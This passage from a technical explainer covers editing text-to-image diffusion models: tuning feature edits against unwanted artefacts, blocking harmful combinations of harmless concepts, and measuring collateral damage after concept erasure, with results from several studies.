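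The strength of the edits probably explains much of the rest. DeLeaker multiplies scores by 1.2, and *Rectify Then Diffuse* moves the noise by 2%. Many of Mazur and colleagues' edits were far stronger, and some destroyed the object. So it is reasonable to expect a mild edit to a well-chosen feature to work, and to switch to replacement when only a very strong edit removes the crossing.

### Choosing the layer, step and strength

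It is best to choose the layer first, using the same small $\rho$ for every candidate. The engineer edits one layer at a time, generates images from the challenge prompt with the same seeds, and counts both the crossings and the intact zebras. In FLUX.1, the double-stream blocks are a sensible place to start. In SDXL, the last block before the network's narrowest part worked best in Baker's preliminary tests.

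The edit should cover the steps in which the crossing becomes fixed. These are probably early steps, which the prompt-switching test can confirm. Ending the edit soon afterwards lets the remaining steps repair small faults.

Strength is best set last, because the same edit has a larger total effect over ten steps than over three. A good first test is to set the feature to zero. If crossings remain, the engineer can gradually reverse the feature and stop at the weakest setting that works on seeds not used for tuning. If doubling the strength no longer makes crossings rarer, a stronger edit will mostly add damage, and it is better to try another feature or layer.

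The finished images usually show which setting is wrong:

| What the images show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing is gone, but so is the original composition | The edit is too strong in the first steps | Lower the strength or start a step later |
| The paint has faded, but a crossing-shaped patch remains | The edit starts too late | Start earlier |
| Textures look wrong and the crossing is still there | The layer is too close to the output | Move to a middle block |
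| The zebra has lost its stripes | The direction or region includes the animal | Choose a narrower feature or mask |
| Objects become shapeless or other parts of the image change | The strength is too high | Return to the last setting that helped, or replace activations instead |

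## Blocking a combination while keeping its parts

A developer may want an image model to draw children and to draw wine, but not a child drinking wine. Erasing either concept from the model would prevent that picture but also spoil many harmless ones. Which defence can work depends on where the harm comes from. Sometimes the model adds unsafe content that nobody requested. In other cases it draws what the prompt describes, and the harm comes from what viewers infer, as with a smiling family in front of a burning house.

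Someone who hasn't seen the prompt can tell the two apart by listing everything in the picture. If the list includes an unsafe item that the prompt didn't request, suppression can help. Otherwise, a defence has to act on the combination.

### When the model adds unsafe content

In an early test of added content, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, combined the word "body" with each of 50 country names and generated 100 images per country with Stable Diffusion. A detector found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average, and in over 75% for Japan. They had expected images such as body comparisons with lightly dressed people, or national flags.

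The training data showed the same pattern. Among the 100 training images that CLIP rated closest to the words for Japan, about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. The experiment shows that the country affects the rate when the prompt also contains "body". It didn't test the same countries with a neutral noun, such as "street", so its results can't establish how much of the effect depends on the combination.

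Schramowski and colleagues' remedy extends guidance with a third prediction, $\epsilon_S$, made from a text that lists unsafe concepts:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}+s\left[(\epsilon_{\text{cond}}-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}})-\mu\odot(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}})\right].$$

An ordinary negative prompt pushes on every number in the prediction. Here $\mu$ decides for each number separately:

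$$\mu_k=\begin{cases}\min\left(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon_{\text{cond},k}-\epsilon_{S,k}|\right) & \text{if } \epsilon_{\text{cond},k}-\epsilon_{S,k}<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ and the scale $s_S$ set how much of the image the method changes. (The formula printed in the paper has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the text describes a cap at 1.) In the strong setting, the push starts only after seven steps, to preserve much of the original composition.

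With that setting, nudity in the country test fell to 9.25% on average and 12.0% for Japan. Countries that had more nudity before the change still tended to have more afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52. On I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users' prompts, the share of images flagged as inappropriate fell from 39% to 13%. With a negative prompt, it was 18%. An automatic text check rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them.

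The method depends on the model having learned what the unsafe content looks like, because $\epsilon_S$ comes from the model itself. This assumption is reasonable for nudity but much less certain for a meaning that arises only when a viewer sees two ordinary things together.

### When the harm lies in the combination

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, built a benchmark for this second situation. They called it TwoHamsters, after animals that live peacefully alone but fight when housed together. It contains 51 pairs of concepts, each harmless alone and harmful in combination:

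| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

The prompts include 5,851 that combine a harmful pair, 11,702 that contain only one element, and smaller sets for safe combinations and image editing. The paper gives a total of 20,073, but the groups it lists add up to 19,573. The researchers tested ten text-to-image models and three systems that also accept images.

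Their measures rest on two yes-or-no judgments about each image. Let $A=1$ if both elements appear and $U=1$ if the image is unsafe. Over $N$ harmful-pair prompts,

$$\text{UAR}=\frac{\sum A}{N},\qquad \text{MDR}=1-\frac{\sum UA}{N},\qquad \text{CMDR}=1-\frac{\sum UA}{\sum A}.$$

UAR, the unsafe alignment rate, measures how often the model draws both elements. MDR, the defence rate, is the share of prompts that don't produce the harmful combination for any reason, including a missing element. CMDR, the conditional defence rate, counts only images with both elements and measures how many of them are safe. The three are linked by

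$$1-\text{MDR}=\text{UAR}\times(1-\text{CMDR}).$$

A fourth measure, SAR, is the share of safe two-element prompts for which both elements appear.

| Model | UAR | CMDR | MDR | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 14.67% | 58.54% | 57.60% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 6.81% | 28.45% | 89.80% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 3.09% | 9.45% | 96.60% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 0.93% | 1.57% | 99.40% |

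FLUX.1 drew both elements for 99.35% of the harmful-pair prompts and avoided the harmful combination for only 1.57% (its MDR). Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears far safer mostly because it often omits an element; it drew both for only 48.59% of the prompts. At that rate, even with FLUX.1's conditional defence rate, its MDR would be about 52%, so missing elements account for roughly 50 of the 57 percentage points between the two models.

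Zhang and colleagues' prompt selection exaggerates FLUX.1's figures. They generated an image for each candidate prompt with FLUX.1 and used CLIP to discard prompts whose image didn't match the intended concepts, which removed about 60,000 of 80,000. Annotators then checked that the harm was visible in these images. The final set therefore contains only prompts that FLUX.1 had already rendered as intended, and FLUX.1's failure rate on unselected prompts may well be lower. The other models were also tested on these prompts, which were chosen to suit FLUX.1.

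The automatic judge is another weakness. It was trained on TwoHamsters, and its safety scores correlated well with people's on that benchmark (0.83) but only moderately on combinations it hadn't seen (0.49). It may have learned to treat any image containing both elements as harmful, however they are arranged, which would push CMDR towards zero.

People can also disagree about the labels, because they can't tell from an image alone how it will be used. A picture of a city in a disaster can cause panic if someone passes it off as news, but it can also illustrate an article about emergency planning.

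### Is there an unsafe concept inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues examined FLUX.1's attention maps to see whether the model represents the harmful meaning of the combined elements. The maps located each requested element but showed no separate pattern for the harm. In CLIP's representation, images of the combinations lay near or between images of the individual elements and didn't form a separate unsafe group. The researchers conclude that the model draws the parts faithfully without clearly representing what they mean together.

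This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. No word in these prompts names the harm, so the attention maps were unlikely to show it. CLIP also evaluates the finished image rather than the denoiser's internal state. A stronger test would look for sparse features that activate only when both elements are present. If none exist, steering and subtraction can only target the harmless parts.

### Filters and detectors

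Most existing filters look for content that is unsafe in any context. Stable Diffusion's safety filter caught none of the images of harmful combinations generated by FLUX.1, and another detector for sexual images caught 0.6%. Among broader image classifiers, LlavaGuard caught 46.9% and Q16, which detects inappropriate images in general, caught 52.9%.

A filter that reads only the prompt caught 83.1%, and combining it with Q16 raised this to 92.1%. However, the published precision and accuracy imply that the text filter, alone or combined with Q16, wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless items, compared with about 1% for Q16 alone. The test set contained more than ten harmful items for every harmless one, so even a filter that flagged everything would have scored well.

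Zhang and colleagues then trained two image detectors on their own data, in two ways. In one, the training and test images could show the same pairs. In the other, the test contained only pairs that the detector hadn't seen:

| Detector | Harmful images caught before training | After training, familiar pairs | After training, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
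| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

Training helped even on unseen pairs, so the detectors learned something general, but much of the improvement came from recognising particular pairs. MultiHeaded's overall score on unseen pairs implies that about half of the images it flagged were harmless. New associations between ordinary things keep appearing, so the results on familiar pairs overstate how well the detectors would work in everyday use.

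A detector may generalise better if it is trained to explain how the parts relate. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried this on social media posts whose images are each harmless but together convey something harmful. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, MiShield, to write three sentences before its verdict. The sentences name the relevant things in the images, state how they are connected, and draw a conclusion about safety.

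| Judge | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| MiShield | 92.0% | 90.2% |

General-purpose models can thus detect joint meaning far better than a conventional moderation service, though some block more harmless posts than others. Lv and colleagues drew their training and test examples from the same dataset and didn't hold out particular combinations, so their results don't show that MiShield avoids the drop that Zhang and colleagues found. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to a single generated image.

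### Representing a combination and its theme

A judge outside the generator can be switched off by anyone who has the model's files. Changing the weights is harder to undo, and Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, developed a way to do this for combinations. Their method, COGFD, writes a combination as concepts joined by "and":

$$m=c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_k .$$

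For underage drinking, the concepts $c_i$ might be a child, drinking and wine. The goal is to make the model unlikely to generate the theme while keeping it able to generate each $c_i$. Erasing one wording isn't enough, because the same theme can appear with a teenager and beer.

COGFD therefore starts by building a graph of related descriptions. One copy of GPT-4 proposes them and a second copy checks them. The graph uses three relations:

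- Equivalence links descriptions with the same meaning, such as "kids drink wine" and "children consume wine".
- Inclusion links a description to more specific cases.
- Conjunction links a combination to its separate parts.

In one example, the first copy listed "youth drinks beverage" under underage drinking. The second copy changed the beverage to an alcoholic one. Without that correction, the method might also have erased children drinking juice. The program then picks new combinations from the graph and repeats the process.

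*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for single concepts. Its method uses WordNet, a dictionary of word categories, to recognise that a poodle is a mammal, so a request to erase mammals also covers poodles. On a benchmark of such cases, the method's evasion score was 10.0, compared with 29.5 for ordinary Semantic Surgery. But WordNet doesn't record what a child and a glass of wine mean together, which is why COGFD needs a language model.

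Dai and colleagues also show that removing one part of a combination can change the parts that remain. When Semantic Surgery erased the car from a prompt for a yellow car and a green tree, the tree took on the car's yellow. Their method reduces such transfers by adjusting the text vectors during the early steps.

### Training the model to separate the parts

The second stage of COGFD fine-tunes the cross-attention layers. It compares the model being trained, $\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\tilde\theta$. For a prompt $p$, it adds up the differences between their noise predictions over the early denoising steps:

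$$D(p)=\sum_{t\in\text{early}}\left\lVert \phi_\theta(x_t,p,t)-\phi_{\tilde\theta}(x_t,p,t)\right\rVert .$$

The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\,D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)},\qquad \alpha=0.1 .$$

The first term falls as the model's prediction for the combination moves away from the original. The second rises if the predictions for the separate parts move too.

The formula strongly protects the parts. Before training, all the distances are zero and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Changing the combination can reduce the loss by at most 0.1. If the parts' distances add up to more than about 0.105, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the loss is higher than at the start however much the combination has changed. The formula doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the combination.

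Training on early denoising steps blocks combinations more effectively than training on late ones. Nie and colleagues measured CLIP similarity between images and prompts after training on different parts of the process. Training on the first quarter of the steps lowered similarity for the erased combinations from 33.1 to 22.4, but lowered it for the separate concepts only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter left the combinations at 31.0. Without the conjunction links, which specify what to protect, similarity for the separate concepts dropped to 25.0.

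### How well combination erasure works

Nie and colleagues first tested combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained each model until a classifier no longer recognised the object or the style in images of the erased combination. They then tested whether the object still appeared in other styles, and the style with other objects. The other methods in the table were designed to erase single concepts.

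| Method | Object recognised in other styles | Style recognised with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

Several methods preserved one part while damaging the other. SalUn, for example, kept the objects but lost more than half of the styles. COGFD kept both the objects and the styles.

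The researchers built a set of ten harmful themes, mostly concerning minors, with 100 descriptions each. They trained on one description per theme and generated five images for each of the other 99. In every theme, people found fewer harmful images with COGFD than with any of the five other methods. But COGFD used GPT-4 to expand the single description into a list, while the other methods had only the original. Giving them the same list would show how much of COGFD's advantage comes from its training loss.

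Zhang and colleagues later tested COGFD and eight other methods on SDXL, using ten pairs from TwoHamsters. Each method was given the pair to block, so this should have been easier than the detectors' test on unseen pairs.

| Method | Harmful combination avoided | Single elements drawn | Safe pairs drawn | Other harmful pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 95.9% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Negative prompt | 34.1% | 94.5% | 83.6% | 71.8% |
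| COGFD | 37.6% | 95.4% | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| ESD | 39.9% | 93.3% | 88.6% | 71.9% |
| KSCU | 44.6% | 91.3% | 88.2% | 71.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness, partly because of the fall in the last column. But that column counts other harmful pairs from the same benchmark, so a drop there isn't clearly a loss. COGFD left single elements and safe pairs almost untouched. Its main weakness is that the harmful combination still appeared for 62% of the prompts.

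The gap between the two sets of results may come from the change of model, since most of these methods were designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion and the researchers used default settings. The prompts also differ. Those in TwoHamsters describe whole scenes, and a model may recognise a short phrase such as "child drinking wine" as the erased combination but miss it in a longer description.

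Combination erasure is suitable only when the requested elements themselves form the unwanted picture. It would be the wrong fix for the zebra crossing, because applying it to "a zebra and a street" would teach the model not to draw the two together, when the user wants both in the same picture.

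## Checking for damage after an edit

Counting unwanted crossings can't be the whole test of a repair, because a model that produced only black images would never draw one. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about concept erasure in general. In earlier experiments, some colour edits destroyed the object, and strong edits to sparse features left artefacts. An acceptance test has to check for such damage, both in the repaired pictures and in pictures from prompts that never produced the fault.

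### A score sheet

The engineer first finalizes the edit, including its strength, and writes down the limits the results must meet to pass. The original and edited models then generate images from the same prompts and seeds, none of which the engineer used for tuning. People, or an automatic judge that people have checked, label the images with the model's identity hidden.

The numbers in this example are invented. The edit is meant to stop the prompt "a zebra and a street" from producing a zebra crossing. Each check uses 300 images from each version of the model. Unrequested crossings may appear in at most 10% of images, and no other score may fall by more than 5 percentage points.

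| Check | Example prompt | Original | Edited | Result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested crossing, new combinations | a zebra and a car park | 48% | 7% | Pass | Crossings return on other surfaces |
| Unrequested crossing, paraphrases | a striped wild horse on a road | 44% | 9% | Pass | Crossings return when "zebra" isn't in the prompt |
| Requested elements present | a zebra and a street | 90% | 87% | Pass | The animal or the street is missing |
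| Neighbouring concepts intact | a striped awning | 93% | 81% | Fail | Awnings and lane markings come out plain |
| Crossing present when requested | a pedestrian crossing | 95% | 38% | Fail | The road is bare |
| Attributes on the right object | a zebra and a red car | 76% | 74% | Pass | The zebra turns red |
| Free of visible faults | all of the above | 89% | 86% | Pass | Warped legs, smears, garbled signs |

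This edit fails, although it removed most of the unrequested crossings. The two failures suggest that the edit removes painted stripes in general, so the engineer should look for a narrower feature or direction. For a safety edit, the engineer would reverse the limit on requested crossings, because the concept should disappear even when a prompt names it.

With 300 images from each version and a rate near 90%, the 95% interval around a difference is about 5 points either way. A measured fall of 3 points is therefore compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall of 8 points, so confirming a borderline pass takes more images.

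### New combinations and paraphrases

An edit may work only on prompts like those used to tune it. For example, the detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained on harmful pairs caught far fewer images when tested on new pairs.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found a similar weakness in six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 64 prompts for each of 79 everyday objects by adding sizes, colours and materials. Models edited to remove "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Across all prompts for an erased object, the object still appeared in about 23% to 35% of images, compared with 92% before the edit. Erasing a whole category was even less effective. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images.

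An erased object can also reappear when the prompt uses a synonym. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested AdvUnlearn, a method that trains the model against adversarial prompts. CLIP recognised the erased object in 8.7% of images when the prompt named it, but in 39.1% when the prompt used a paraphrase such as "kitten" for "cat".

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, wrote prompts that avoid the concept's name. They searched training captions for words that often appear with it, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for a horse. For a crossing, these words might include "traffic lights" and "pedestrians". Such prompts matter more here than in ordinary erasure, because the prompt never names an unrequested concept.

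### Neighbouring concepts, and the concept itself

Amara and colleagues built their benchmark to find accidental damage. It covers more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relationship between them: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles, members of one category (goldfish and guppy), and things people often name together (sun and moon). They applied five methods to Stable Diffusion and generated ten images for each prompt.

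CLIP recognised objects that look like the one to be erased in 85.0% of the original model's images. Four of the methods lowered this to between 64% and 66%. The fifth, UCE, lowered it only to 82.7%, but left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of images. The damage to artists' styles was greater. Receler lowered recognition of similar artists from 69.0% to 22.8%.

When Amara and colleagues erased cats from a model, they tried to protect related concepts by adding tigers, panthers and similar animals to a list of concepts to keep. Images of those animals improved, but the model began to generate cats again.

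The prompt closest to a faulty one is the same prompt without the wording that causes the fault. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested such prompts after removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, rewriting unsafe prompts such as "a naked man" as "a man". A score for whether the image showed the requested content fell by 37% with the method MACE, but by only 2% with UCE. For the crossing, the matching prompts would be a zebra on grass and a street without a zebra.

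Most erasure experiments don't show that a requested crossing would survive, because the researchers wanted the concept to disappear even when the prompt named it. A method that scored perfectly on such a benchmark would fail this check completely.

### Attributes, counts and positions

Saha and colleagues erased "couch" from the model and then prompted it with "a blue couch and a potted plant". The couch disappeared, and the picture showed two blue potted plants. They ran the same test with many pairs, each time giving an attribute to the erased object and none to the other. In the original model, the other object took on the attribute in 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%, depending on the method.

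The edit may not be the only cause of the colour shift. The word "blue" is still in the prompt, and with the couch gone, the plant is the only object left to take the colour. Comparing these pictures with images in which the original model omitted the couch on its own would help show whether the edit itself moves the colour. Either way, the user gets blue plants. A sensible test for the zebra is to put a coloured object next to it and check that both keep their colours.

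Komaei Koma and colleagues measured this kind of damage more broadly, testing 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited to remove nudity on prompts that didn't involve it. On average, scores for placing objects correctly fell by 41%, for colours by 29% and for counting by 23%. A few methods that ruined the model entirely inflate these averages. The median falls were 31%, 15% and 5%, so placement still suffered most, but the original model was already poor at it, scoring only 0.117 out of 1.

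An edit can remove a concept without lowering the average score over all eight skills, but the average doesn't show whether a single skill got worse. The method ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the test images and left the average unchanged, yet the score for positions fell by 31%.

### Why the usual quality scores miss the damage

Researchers usually check for general damage with FID and CLIPScore, mostly on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. As *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out, most of those captions are only weakly related to the erased concept, so these checks miss damage to closely related concepts.

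FID and CLIPScore can also miss wrong colours and counts. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a safe vector. Its FID was better than the original model's (16.23 against 17.23), and its CLIPScore was only slightly lower (25.5 against 26.5). But its score on TIFA, which uses questions about an image's objects, attributes, counts and relations, was 71.6 against the original's 76.3, and the score for food prompts fell by 13%. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, EAP likewise had a slightly better FID than the original model, but its score for positions was 40% lower.

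Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. For a set of $B$ harmless prompts with embeddings $z_i$ (scaled to length 1) and average $\bar z$, they measure the spread

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

and divide the edited model's value by the original's. A ratio below 1 means that the prompts have moved closer together, which makes it harder for the denoiser to tell them apart. The ratio was 0.80 for DES and 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, whose TIFA score was also lower, at 63.1. When the researchers added training terms that preserve the spread and the similarities between nearby prompts, TIFA recovered to 75.4 and the model stayed safe. That is better evidence than the correlation alone. An engineer who edits embeddings can compute this ratio before generating any images.

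CLIPScore does detect severe damage. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), the sparse-autoencoder method SAeUron removed every target from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the average CLIP score for general prompts fell from 25.75 to 14.07. Baker had found that the same method kept other objects in 98.3% of SDXL-Turbo images, so a good result on one model and setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

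People notice faults that none of these scores measure. Amara and colleagues showed 11 participants pairs of images of concepts that the edit should have left alone. The participants preferred the original model's images for quality and found fewer distortions in them, even when the edited images came from UCE, the least damaging of the five methods. The faults included misplaced body parts, cropped objects and nonsense lettering.

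### The entanglement limit

Wang and colleagues argue that some damage to neighbours is unavoidable. They record the activations in one cross-attention layer halfway through generation, averaged over image positions. The activations from all prompts that produce a concept $u$ form its region, which they widen slightly to get $R_u$. Their measure of overlap is the share of this region that also belongs to other concepts:

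$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}.$$

Volumes can't be computed in so many dimensions, so $\kappa$ is estimated from 50 prompts per concept. An activation counts as shared if it is no farther from a neighbouring concept's activation than the typical distance between two of its own concept's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimate is 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. Zebras alone share 30% of the horse activations.

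The argument needs four assumptions:

- The probability that a concept appears changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the activation moves.
- Erasing the concept moves every activation in its region by at least some minimum distance.
- At least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap.
- Activations in the widened part of the region move at least as far as those in the original region.

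Suppose the concept appears with certainty before the edit and with probability at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. By the first assumption, its activations must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The activations in the overlap move equally far, so the average movement $\gamma$ over all other concepts satisfies

$$\gamma\ge\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at about 0.174. At that value, reducing horses to 5% would move other concepts' activations by at least 4.4 on average, and reducing castles to 5% would move them by at least 1.5. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no edit can perfectly erase a concept and also perfectly preserve the others.

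They tested 13 methods on five targets. The neighbours' score is relative to the original model:

| Method | What it changes | Named target absent | Target present with indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | Weights | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| STEREO | Weights | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
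| SEOT | Embedding, temporarily | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Guidance, temporarily | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |

No method removed more than 90% of the named targets while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. Damage also grew with overlap. STEREO's neighbour score was 32.0% for castles but 1.8% for dogs. The trend was much weaker on five further targets, where the neighbour score averaged over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap ($\kappa$) rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

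### How much the limit proves

The third assumption is hard to satisfy. $\kappa$ measures how much of the horse's region other concepts share, but the proof depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall inside that region. If only seven of 100 other concepts resemble a horse, at most 7% of those prompts may fall there, even with a $\kappa$ of 0.81. The bound is therefore more plausible for close neighbours than for everything else the model can draw. It also applies to how activations move, and a donkey's activation can move without making the image of the donkey any worse.

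The link to visible damage rests on experiments, and their choice of neighbours weakens it. The neighbours of "dog" were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs, so a method that erases dogs thoroughly ought to erase them too. Saha and colleagues would count a surviving labrador as a failure, while Wang and colleagues count it as a success. Castles are a fairer test because their neighbours include palaces and cathedrals, and STEREO damaged those badly too. On FLUX, where the researchers couldn't measure $\kappa$ reliably, the ESD method cut the neighbours' score to between 36% and 41% for dogs, cats and castles, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. So selective damage to neighbours is real, though its exact dependence on overlap is less certain. Anyone filling in a score sheet should first decide which variants ought to disappear.

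The limit applies to temporary edits of embeddings or activations as well as to edits of weights, as long as they meet the assumptions. The proof uses only the difference between the original and edited activations, not how the edit produced it. Four of the 13 methods made temporary edits, and they showed the same trade-off. The limit does not apply to a filter that discards finished images, because the filter does not change activations.

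### Acting only when the concept is present

A method that applies the edit only when it detects the concept may avoid much of the damage. If a gate applies the edit to horses but not donkeys, donkey activations don't move. This breaks the fourth assumption, because activations just outside the horse's region no longer have to move with those inside. The estimate of $\kappa$ doesn't rule out such a gate, since two concepts can lie close together in one layer and still be distinguishable in that layer or in the prompt.

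Xiong and colleagues gate their subtraction by a presence score for the whole prompt. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, gate each token separately, editing its value vector in cross-attention only if it resembles the target's. They also choose an edit direction that avoids what the target shares with concepts to be kept. When they erased the cartoon dog Snoopy, the FID between new and original images of Mickey Mouse was 4.4 (lower means more similar). It was 5.7 with an earlier gated method, 60 with an ordinary negative prompt, and 33 to 118 with three methods that change the model.

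The preservation results are impressive, but the experiments didn't include indirect prompts. A gate that compares tokens with "Snoopy" will probably stay closed if the prompt only describes the character. The method could then preserve neighbouring concepts well and still let the model generate the target concept, as the entanglement limit predicts. That would be a serious weakness for unrequested crossings.

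A gate inside the denoiser can respond to the picture as it forms. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, first find $K$ directions that vary most across images of the target, and store them in a matrix $V$. During generation, they average a layer's activation over all positions to get $\bar h$, a vector of $C$ numbers, and compute

$$E=\frac{\lVert V^{\top}\bar h\rVert}{\lVert\bar h\rVert},\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(E-\tau)}},\qquad \tau=\sqrt{K/C}+0.03 .$$

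$E$ is the part of the activation that lies along the target's directions, and $g$ scales the edit between 0 and 1. An activation pointing in a random direction has an $E$ of about $\sqrt{K/C}$, for which $g$ is 0.23. An unrelated picture of that kind therefore still receives almost a quarter of the full edit, although a separate timing factor can reduce this further. Averaging over positions could also hide a small crossing in one corner. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids this by setting features to zero only where a map of 32 by 32 positions detects the target.

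Gates also make mistakes when concepts are similar. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined an activation-steering method used to erase the video-game character Sonic while keeping Snoopy. At the default threshold, the method's gate missed 21% of the Sonic activations and opened for 65% of the Snoopy ones, which turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

Their remedy removes part of what the erasure direction shares with the concepts to be kept. If a share $o$ of the direction's squared length lies in the space those concepts span, they remove a fraction $1-o$ of the shared part. Removing all of it had left Snoopy recognisable when he was the concept to be erased. With partial removal, erasing Snoopy left Mickey recognisable in 99.6% of images, up from 94.6% with ordinary steering. Mickey's FID was still 82, down from 180, so the pictures changed a good deal even though he was still recognisable.

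The score sheet should therefore include the gate's own errors. The engineer records how often the gate stays closed on prompts that produce a crossing, and how often it opens on striped awnings, lane markings and plain streets. If the gate stays closed while an unrequested crossing forms, a stronger edit won't help until the engineer repairs the detector.
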